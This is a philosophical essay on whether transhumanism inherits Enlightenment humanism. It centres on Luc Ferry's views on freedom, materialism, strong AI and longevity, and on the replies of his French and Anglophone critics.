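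Ferry accepts that biology matters. Because he treats it as a situation and not a determination, he can accept whatever biologists discover about genes and behaviour, as long as some margin of choice remains. In *La sagesse des Modernes* he counts his genome among the starting conditions that his freedom cannot change. Transhumanists hope to make the genome at least partly a matter of choice. This would widen what people can choose, but by Ferry's account they are already free without it.

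Ferry's second argument doesn't depend on the robot. He told Charles that when people argue or vote, they claim that they are choosing for themselves, not that their nation, family or unconscious is choosing through them. They may have unconscious motives, but while arguing they have to treat what they say as their own. Someone who says "I believe this only because my genes make me" is no longer giving a reason for the belief.

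### The quarrel with Comte-Sponville

Comte-Sponville accepts the materialism that Ferry fears, and he finds his belief in necessity consoling. If nothing could have happened otherwise, people have always done the best they could, so remorse and anxiety rest on an illusion. He thinks this wisdom prepares people for catastrophes such as the death of someone they love.

Ferry says he would love to agree but can neither believe this nor feel it for more than a moment. He objects that nobody can or should be reconciled to a world that contains Auschwitz and the massacres in Rwanda. This is an old objection to Spinoza, which Ferry calls stupid but true: if we must love everything real, we must love the executioner too. Comte-Sponville answers that his own resistance to the executioner is also part of reality, so he has no reason to give it up. That is a good reply, and Ferry grants that his friend's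 view does not lead to passivity in practice. He still thinks it does in principle, because it treats the possible, the real and the necessary as the same thing.

Comte-Sponville has the stronger argument about materialism. Ferreira reports his view that materialism does not abolish freedom or moral norms, but only prevents people from turning them into absolutes. Many philosophers since Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, usually called compatibilists, have defended a similar view. They would say that the robot is not wicked, because it cannot understand what it is doing or respond to reasons. Telling it that its next victim is a child would not change what it does. A human murderer could have understood and taken notice, and this difference is real even if everything he does has physical causes.

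Ferry also makes materialists sound more fatalistic than they are. He told Charles that the modern version of Spinoza's view is that of the biologist Richard Dawkins, for whom, Ferry says, only the genes are free. But in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) Dawkins writes that humans, alone on earth, can rebel against their genes. So a materialist can accept that humans break with nature, at least as a description of what people do.

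Ferry concedes that his belief in freedom is a postulate, which nobody can test. A person may reasonably live by such a belief, but it is much harder to use it to show what engineers will never be able to build.

### From materialism to the uploaded mind

In his 2023 article, Ferry attributes the three posthumanist hopes of immortality, uploaded minds and strong AI (an artificial system with consciousness and emotions) to materialism. He says people who hold any of these hopes think that humans are already machines, living ones with billions of neurons, and that mind and body are the same thing. Their argument, which he calls strong and stupid, is that someone whose brain is destroyed will think much less well. They add that life and consciousness once came out of inanimate matter in the primeval soup, so they are certain that artificial neurons with sufficiently complex connections will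 one day produce consciousness too.

Ferry replies that he does not believe this "for a second" and that it mainly serves to discredit the search for a longer healthy life. The article gives no further argument against it, so the case has to rest on what he said about freedom in the 1990s.

That argument is too weak to support the conclusion. The robot example shows what people presuppose when they blame someone, not that the presupposition is true. It is even weaker evidence about machines in general, because Ferry stipulates that this robot cannot choose. If a machine could weigh reasons and refuse an order to kill, the example would give no grounds for denying that it was a moral agent.

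Ferry's own view of animals also shows that a being can be conscious without being free. Rousseau's pigeon cannot depart from its instinct, but it feels hunger. A machine's lack of freedom therefore cannot show that it lacks consciousness. A machine that could suffer but not choose would have roughly the status Ferry gives animals, which have no rights but towards which humans have duties.

The link between materialism and conscious machines is also weaker than Ferry suggests. John Searle, who introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980, thought that brains produce consciousness through ordinary biological processes and that running a program is not enough to produce it. David Chalmers denies that consciousness is physical but argues that a silicon system organised exactly like a brain would be conscious. So the possibility of conscious machines neither requires materialism nor follows from it.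 Believers in uploading must also assume that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they are made of. They would still have to explain why the copy is the same person and not a new one with the same memories.

Ferry is right, though, to reject the claim of the materialists he describes that artificial consciousness is certain. The history of life shows only that matter can become conscious in living bodies after a very long evolution. Whether it can do so in silicon is an open question, so it is too strong to call artificial consciousness either "certain" or "absurd".

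Immortality through endless repair of the body is a separate case, because it requires no theory of mind. Ferry admires the work on reversing the ageing of cells that encourages such hopes. He could object, with Condorcet, that accidents would still eventually kill people. *L'homme-Dieu* suggests a deeper objection, which he does not use in 2023. If the sacred is revealed by what mortal beings will risk their lives for, a being that could not die would lose that way of loving, and one with a spare copy would risk very little. This objection applies to posthumanism but not to a longer life, since people who live to 150 can still die for someone. It is not decisive, because an immortal could still give up freedom or comfort for others. In the same book, Ferry also explains why people want immortality. If love gives life its meaning, he writes, then mourning makes the world seem empty, and believers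 escape this only because the God they love cannot die.

### Ferry on AI in 2025 and 2026

Ferry has since written a book on AI, *IA* (2025), which covers the technology from Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to today's language models. According to the book's summary in the French defence libraries' catalogue, most researchers in the field expect a general AI, able to surpass humans in every domain, within ten years. The summary lists seven questions, including "Conscious machines?" and "Towards immortality?", but doesn't answer them. In June 2026, AgoraVox's *La nullité des politiques* (2026) announced a masterclass on AI by Ferry and Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur, but didn't mention consciousness. Neither text indicates that Ferry has changed his mind since 2023, but he now lists machine consciousness among the crucial questions, which suggests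 that he takes it more seriously than he would a "far-fetched" hypothesis.

A general AI in the catalogue's sense is not the same as a strong AI in Ferry's, because a system might outperform people at every task and feel nothing. The abilities of current AI systems therefore do not by themselves test either Ferry's claims about consciousness or his opponents'.

### Two definitions of transhumanism

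The line between transhumanism and posthumanism has moved over the years. Vilaça reports that the 2016 book already distinguished a biological transhumanism from a cybernetic posthumanism. But its "ideal type" of transhumanism still included the quest for immortality and a materialist, determinist and atheist rationalism. It also included utilitarian ethics and opposition to speciesism, the practice of giving humans priority because of their species. Ferry had spent much of the 1990s arguing against most of these ideas.

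In *À quoi bon vivre deux cents ans ?*, Ferry (2019) again separates transhumanism from posthumanism and says that posthumanism rests on the hypothesis that strong AI is possible. By 2023 he has moved both immortality and materialism to the posthumanist side. Five of the six ideas in his new definition, from enhancement to autonomy, are ones he defends. The sixth, the impossibility of immortality, describes what he wants to exclude. He presents the new definition as more complete than the old one and explains that he changed it because the project had developed and new criticisms called for a reply.

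Ferry's tone has also changed. Vilaça complains that the 2016 introduction begins in a biased way, by describing transhumanism as a new ideology with its prophets and clerics. In 2023 Ferry insists that transhumanism's founders were genuine scientists and "not ideologues".

Vilaça objects that transhumanism never implied atheism, and there are Mormon and Christian transhumanist associations. Ferry is right that critics often choose the most ridiculous version of transhumanism because it is the easiest to defeat. Someone can want to stay healthy until 130 without believing in mind uploading.

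The new definition does affect the claim of inheritance, however, because Ferry has removed everything that conflicts with his humanism, so what remains naturally agrees with it. The definition fairly describes the project he defends, but it describes the transhumanist movement poorly. Ferry calls believers in posthumanism a tiny and marginal minority. Yet Vilaça notes that Ferry's 2016 book gave a prominent place to Ray Kurzweil, who is best known for predicting that humans will merge with machines. The Transhumanist Declaration, which Ferry cited in the same book, also includes any future artificial minds in its concern for well-being.

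The materialism that Ferry excludes was also part of the Enlightenment. Julien Offray de La Mettrie published *L'homme machine* in 1747, eight years before Rousseau's second Discourse, so those who believe that humans are machines can claim an eighteenth-century ancestor. The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois has defended transhumanism as a materialist humanism. Ferry told Charles that the French thinkers of the eighteenth century were much more materialist than the Germans, and that for him the philosophical Enlightenment was far more German than French. When he says that transhumanism inherits the Enlightenment and posthumanism does not, he is thinking mainly of Kant, and of Rousseau as Kant read him.

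## Critics who see a rupture, and defenders who accept the inheritance on other grounds

Most of Ferry's French critics are humanists too, and they think transhumanists have either broken with the Enlightenment or inherited the worst part of it. Other philosophers agree with Ferry that transhumanism is a form of humanism, but for reasons he rejects.

### Progress or replacement

The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier (2023) denies that transhumanism is an heir of the Enlightenment. In *L’avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l’humain*, he calls the claim a fallacy that sometimes helps transhumanists spread their ideas. He argues that progress is continuous and preserves humanity's chances, whereas transhumanists are waiting for a mutation, such as the arrival of a self-conscious machine, which would be a rupture. They propose to eliminate birth, suffering, illness, ageing and death, and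 Besnier thinks human beings would no longer exist without all five.

Some of Besnier's examples are extreme. The British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick blames language for lies and discord, and hopes to replace it with direct communication between brains. The transhumanist Anders Sandberg defends "morphological freedom", the right to reshape one's body as technology allows. Besnier adds that transhumanists leave no room for inner life, because they describe people as systems of stimulus and response, as the behaviourist B. F. Skinner did. Comte-Sponville, who wrote the foreword, sums this up as a dream of getting rid of language, the body and even consciousness. Including consciousness goes too far, since people who want to upload their minds hope to keep it.

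Besnier's argument also challenges Ferry's praise of the move from heteronomy to autonomy. On his account, what Ferry regards as a gain in freedom is closer to self-contempt. He draws on Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, who in the 1950s saw people increasingly refusing to owe their existence to birth, which nobody chooses. Anders thought people had become ashamed of themselves beside the things they manufacture, which are more powerful and easier to replace. He told of a dying man who asked whether someone could preserve him like tinned fruit.

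Yet Besnier accepts Ferry's starting premise. He says that intelligence is the ability to resist automatic, instinctive responses, and that humans can also do things that serve no purpose, such as writing poetry. He fears that digital culture, which constantly invites people to react, is weakening this ability.

Besnier's claim that progress excludes rupture is weak. Condorcet wrote during the French Revolution, and one of his epochs begins with the invention of printing. Besnier is more convincing when he argues that progress has to benefit those who were supposed to progress. If conscious machines replaced humans, humans would not have progressed, however capable the machines were. But Ferry rejects that future too. A woman who is healthy at 130 still talks, has a body and will die, so Besnier's argument applies to her only if her treatment is a step towards replacing humans.

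### Changing society or changing bodies

Nicolas Le Dévédec, a sociologist at HEC Montréal, objects even to the modest version of transhumanism. In a 2016 Le Figaro article, summarised by the bioethics news site Gènéthique, he wrote that Enlightenment thinkers wanted to improve society and living conditions through politics, whereas transhumanists want to change human beings through technology. Employees who take drugs to keep up with an exhausting job, for example, adapt to it, and nobody has to ask why the job is exhausting. Le Dévédec calls such adaptation the most perfect form of depoliticisation. He also asks whether enhancement would be desirable even if it were safe, free and open to everyone, so better rules alone would not satisfy him.

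European officials once made much the same distinction. In 2002, a report for the American National Science Foundation proposed combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to improve human performance. Hottois (2013), in *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, describes how a European report responded in 2004 with the slogan of engineering *for* the mind and body, not *of* them. Its rapporteur, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, wanted technology to improve knowledge, homes and cities, and medicine to be limited to healing.

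Le Dévédec has since conceded part of Ferry's claim, writing in *« Sans limites »* (2021) that transhumanists are in a way right to claim a connection with Enlightenment humanism. He follows the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who found two competing ideals in modernity. One is autonomy, the ideal of people making their own rules, individually and together, on which democracy rests. The other is unlimited mastery of nature, which Castoriadis associated with capitalism. On this view, transhumanists inherit the ideal of mastery and neglect autonomy.

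Ferry says the opposite, that transhumanists increase autonomy. But Le Dévédec, following a distinction made by the philosopher Aurélien Berlan, would call much of what Ferry has in mind *deliverance*, the removal of a burden. Autonomy in Berlan's sense means taking charge of one's life instead of handing it to institutions. A better heart delivers a patient from a weakness, but may leave him more dependent on a hospital and a manufacturer. Le Dévédec also attacks the ideal of breaking away itself, for which he uses Ferry's word, *arrachement*. He considers it an illusion about the living world that has helped to devastate that world.

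The contrast between politics and technology is too sharp. Governments organise vaccination, which changes the body's defences, and Ferry wants genetic medicine in addition to schools and pensions. Still, drugs may be cheaper than reform, and Le Dévédec's worry is reasonable wherever a society makes excessive demands and treats failure to meet them as a defect in its members. A 2009 report for the European Parliament, which Hottois also summarises, warned that a competitive society makes adequate behaviour look deficient and so treats normal states as medical problems. Neither Ferry nor Le Dévédec has settled the empirical question of whether enhancement would displace reform.

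### Innovation without progress

Olivier Rey, a mathematician turned philosopher, thinks the Enlightenment's idea of progress has largely disappeared, and that transhumanism belongs to what replaced it. He starts from Jean-François Lyotard's *La condition postmoderne* (1979), which argues that two grand narratives had sustained modern science. In one, knowledge would free people from superstition and from their old masters. In the other, which inspired nineteenth-century German universities, knowledge fulfilled the life of the mind. The twentieth century discredited both, because science proved as useful for enslaving people as for freeing them. Efficiency then became the main test of knowledge. In *Le serpenteau transhumaniste*, Rey (2020) describes this as a change from progress to praise of mere innovation, which may or may not be progress.

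Rey (2019) argues in *L'avenir du transhumanisme* that the old narratives concerned humanity as a whole, whereas transhumanists address individuals. Like Ferry, he does not consider immortality and uploaded minds serious prospects, but he thinks promising them is commercially useful. Extravagant promises keep people interested when they begin to doubt that the latest innovation is worth the trouble, and companies can profit from these promises even if nobody ever fulfils them.

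Rey thinks people would really get something closer to permanent supervision. In 2017 Verily, Google's health subsidiary, announced that it would sequence the genomes of 10,000 people and monitor them for at least four years, partly through a watch with sensors that they would wear all the time. Rey allows that this may bring some benefits, but he thinks being healthy means not having to worry about one's health. He also imagines the owners of a system of implants switching them off to subdue protesters. A milder version of this dependence already exists. The American company Second Sight nearly went bankrupt in 2020, and some 350 blind people had retinal implants that it no longer supported.

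Rey's best argument is that the pressure to compete can limit the free choice on which Ferry relies heavily. Doping harms athletes in the long run, but someone whose only way out of poverty is to win may need to take the drugs anyway. Once enough people accept an enhancement, those who decline it may lose their place. Ferry's comparison with marriage for love fails here because people can usually stay single without losing their jobs.

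Rey goes too far, though, when he says the social question does not exist for transhumanists. James Hughes, who directed the World Transhumanist Association, wants the state to decide which enhancements everyone should be able to get. *From Chance to Choice*, the book whose title Ferry uses as a slogan, is about equality of opportunity, and transhumanists often cite it. Rey's description fits the movement's libertarians much better. It also partly fits the British philosopher John Harris, who defends enhancement mainly because it benefits the individuals who want it and treats greater equality as a welcome consequence.

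### A nature that people receive

Catholic critics object to an earlier step in Ferry's argument, the claim that humans have no essence. The priest Enguerrand de Lorgeril holds that freedom has limits because human beings did not create themselves. He cites Pope Francis, who was quoting Benedict XVI, as saying that man is spirit and will but also nature. People must exist before they can choose anything, so the nature they receive is a condition of their freedom and not merely an obstacle to it.

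Leo XIV starts from the same idea in *Magnifica humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical, mainly about AI. LaPresse (2026) quotes his call to safeguard the "magnificent humanity which has been given to us". He also warns of serious dangers in transhumanism and posthumanism, according to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*.

François-Xavier Bellamy, Ferry's opponent in the 2016 debate, had made a related case about education. In *Les déshérités* (2014) he argued that people become free through the culture handed down to them, and he blamed Descartes, Rousseau and Bourdieu for teaching the French to distrust this transmission. His point against Ferry is that people must receive their language and traditions before they can pull away from them. Ferry can accept this, since he agrees with Kant that humans need education. The argument is also harder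 to apply to the body, because a gene for a fatal disease doesn't enable the child who inherits it to do anything new, as a language does.

De Lorgeril's most persuasive source is Albert Camus, who was not a Christian. Camus argued in *L'homme révolté* (1951) that people rebel against an oppressor, as Spartacus did, because the oppressor has crossed a limit they feel in themselves. He thought this limit suggests a nature common to all humans. Ferry therefore has to explain what slavery violates if humans have no nature.

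### A humanism after Darwin

Gilbert Hottois reaches a conclusion close to Ferry's from premises that Ferry rejects. He says that transhumanism, rightly understood, is progressive humanism that has taken account of modern science. He thinks traditional humanists have mostly failed to do so. They accepted Copernicus, but their picture of humanity is still largely pre-Darwinian, because it includes history but hardly any evolution. They therefore expect people to improve only through education, fairer institutions and better surroundings. Hottois sees no reason to exclude the body from improvement if the human species is an unfinished product of evolution.

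Hottois calls this outlook materialist, but he does not claim to know what matter ultimately is. His materialism changes with science and its instruments, and he accepts that matter can be alive, think and be conscious. This is very different from the "simple natural mechanics" that Ferry fears. Hottois also extends moral concern to any being that can feel, suffer and flourish, whereas Ferry reserves rights for humans.

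Hottois still calls the evolutionary outlook "dangerous", because people could apply it brutally and produce a barbarous posthuman world. He concludes that transhumanists must keep some of the values of the religious and humanist traditions, such as tolerance and respect for persons. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, similarly argues that unchecked competition could eliminate art and other activities that people value for their own sake. He suggests that a world government or a benevolent superintelligent machine might have to steer evolution. These materialists, like Ferry, therefore refuse to take natural selection as a model.

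Murilo Vilaça does not object to the project Ferry defends, but he thinks the 2016 book misdescribes the transhumanists who support it. Ferry introduces the subject through its opponents, Fukuyama, Sandel and Habermas. He presents transhumanism as an American ideology, although many of its leading philosophers have worked at Oxford. Rey cites two historians who traced the word itself to Jean Coutrot, a French engineer of the late 1930s. Ferry also says that transhumanists consider the old medical distinction between the normal and the pathological obsolete. Vilaça replies that they do not want to abandon healing, which they regard as one kind of enhancement, and that not all of them believe science will answer every human question.

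These corrections matter because Ferry argues from an "ideal type", a composite portrait of the movement. Hughes's social democracy, Harris's individualism and Bostrom's plans for steering evolution have different intellectual origins, and the case for an Enlightenment inheritance is stronger for some than for others.

### Was perfectibility ever meant for the body?

Some Enlightenment writers, including Condorcet and his friend the physician Pierre Cabanis, certainly meant human improvement to include the body. In an 1802 work, Cabanis complained that people had bred better animals while neglecting their own species, and urged them to "dare to revise and correct the work of nature". Le Dévédec cites these words as evidence of the ideal of mastery, but they also support Ferry's genealogy. Le Dévédec is wrong to add that Condorcet invited people to escape their finitude, since Condorcet expected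 everybody to die.

Le Dévédec's original contrast still holds as a difference of degree, since transhumanists give far more attention than Condorcet did to changing the body directly. Ferry appeals to Rousseau. Condorcet and Cabanis would support his argument better here, but Cabanis compared the brain's production of thought to the stomach's digestion of food, so citing him would bring back the materialism that Ferry wants to keep out.

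### Can transhumanism be separated from posthumanism?

Ferry replies by defining transhumanism and posthumanism as separate, as he did in 2023, but many transhumanists do not keep to this distinction. Le Dévédec quotes Bostrom's hope that people will "eventually manage to become post-human", and the French transhumanist Marc Roux's hope for a life of several centuries, in theory of indefinite length. Hottois, too, considers the border between the transhuman and the posthuman blurred and unpredictable.

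Part of this dispute is about words. In a 2008 essay, Bostrom counts as posthuman anyone whose healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what people can now reach without new technology. By that definition, Ferry's healthy 150-year-old might already be posthuman while still sharing the human condition in Ferry's sense. Some people also accept one project and reject the other. Vilaça mentions Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who defends some enhancement but has written against radical enhancement.

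Ferry can set uploading and conscious machines apart fairly easily, because they require different technologies. Setting a limit on length of life is harder, because his reasons for living to 150 are equally reasons for living to 300, and the same research on cells could serve both aims. He could consistently reply that any length is acceptable as long as people remain mortal, but that would exclude very little of what biologists are trying to do.

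### Does humanism need a non-materialist account of freedom?

Comte-Sponville and Hottois are both materialists and humanists, but they disagree about transhumanism. Like Montaigne, Comte-Sponville argues for a humanism of finitude, in which people try to live a human life well instead of surpassing it, while Hottois wants to surpass it. Ferry, who rejects materialism, is closer to Hottois on medicine. So materialism does not determine what someone thinks of enhancement, and people can evidently hold humanist values without sharing Ferry's view of the will.

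Ferry replies that materialists are inconsistent whenever they praise or blame anyone, and no experiment could settle the matter. He could also cite Hottois's admission that transhumanists must take some of their values from older traditions, and argue that materialism cannot supply a morality by itself. That is probably true, but it does not follow that morality requires a will exempt from cause and effect. Someone who attributes all thought and choice to the brain can still learn respect for persons from Kant.

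### Does human nature have moral authority?

Ferry's critics disagree among themselves. Le Dévédec (2017), in *Entre la sacralisation de la vie et l’essentialisation de la nature humaine*, examines Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council from 2001 to 2005. He credits Kass with seeing that dignity belongs to people with bodies, so that treating the body as raw material degrades the person. But he rejects both men's idea of human nature as dogmatic, and objects that Kass ultimately appeals to religion. Le Dévédec opposes enhancement, but he agrees with Ferry on this point.

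Ferry answers all appeals to nature as he answers Cicero, by arguing that without a divine order nature only describes how things have been. This does not fully answer Camus, whose evidence is human rebellion rather than the cosmos. Ferry could reply that slavery violates freedom, and that freedom does not depend on any further human essence. The limit Spartacus felt concerned what one person may do to another. It gives no reason to stop an adult from replacing his own heart, but it may give a reason to restrain parents who design a child.

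Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher, tries to defend the authority of what is given without relying on religion. He thinks the desire to master human nature is itself a fault, because people should be grateful for their talents as gifts. Hottois reports the bioethicist Arthur Caplan's reply that a gift requires a giver, and that there is none in nature. Caplan is right about the metaphor, but Sandel has another argument that does not depend on it. People help pay for other people's misfortunes partly because they know that their own health and talents are also a matter of luck. If parents could choose their children's genes, their neighbours might ask why they should help pay for a disability that the parents could have prevented.

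This is a serious problem for Ferry because he compares genetic medicine to the welfare state, which depends on that solidarity. Some disabled people also fear that public support will shrink as their numbers do. The nearest evidence comes from prenatal screening. France offers screening for Down's syndrome to all pregnant women and still pays for the care of people who have it, so choice does not automatically destroy solidarity. Ferry could add that public health insurance already covers smokers' cancers, which shows that people will help others whose misfortune was avoidable. He would still have to persuade voters to keep doing so.
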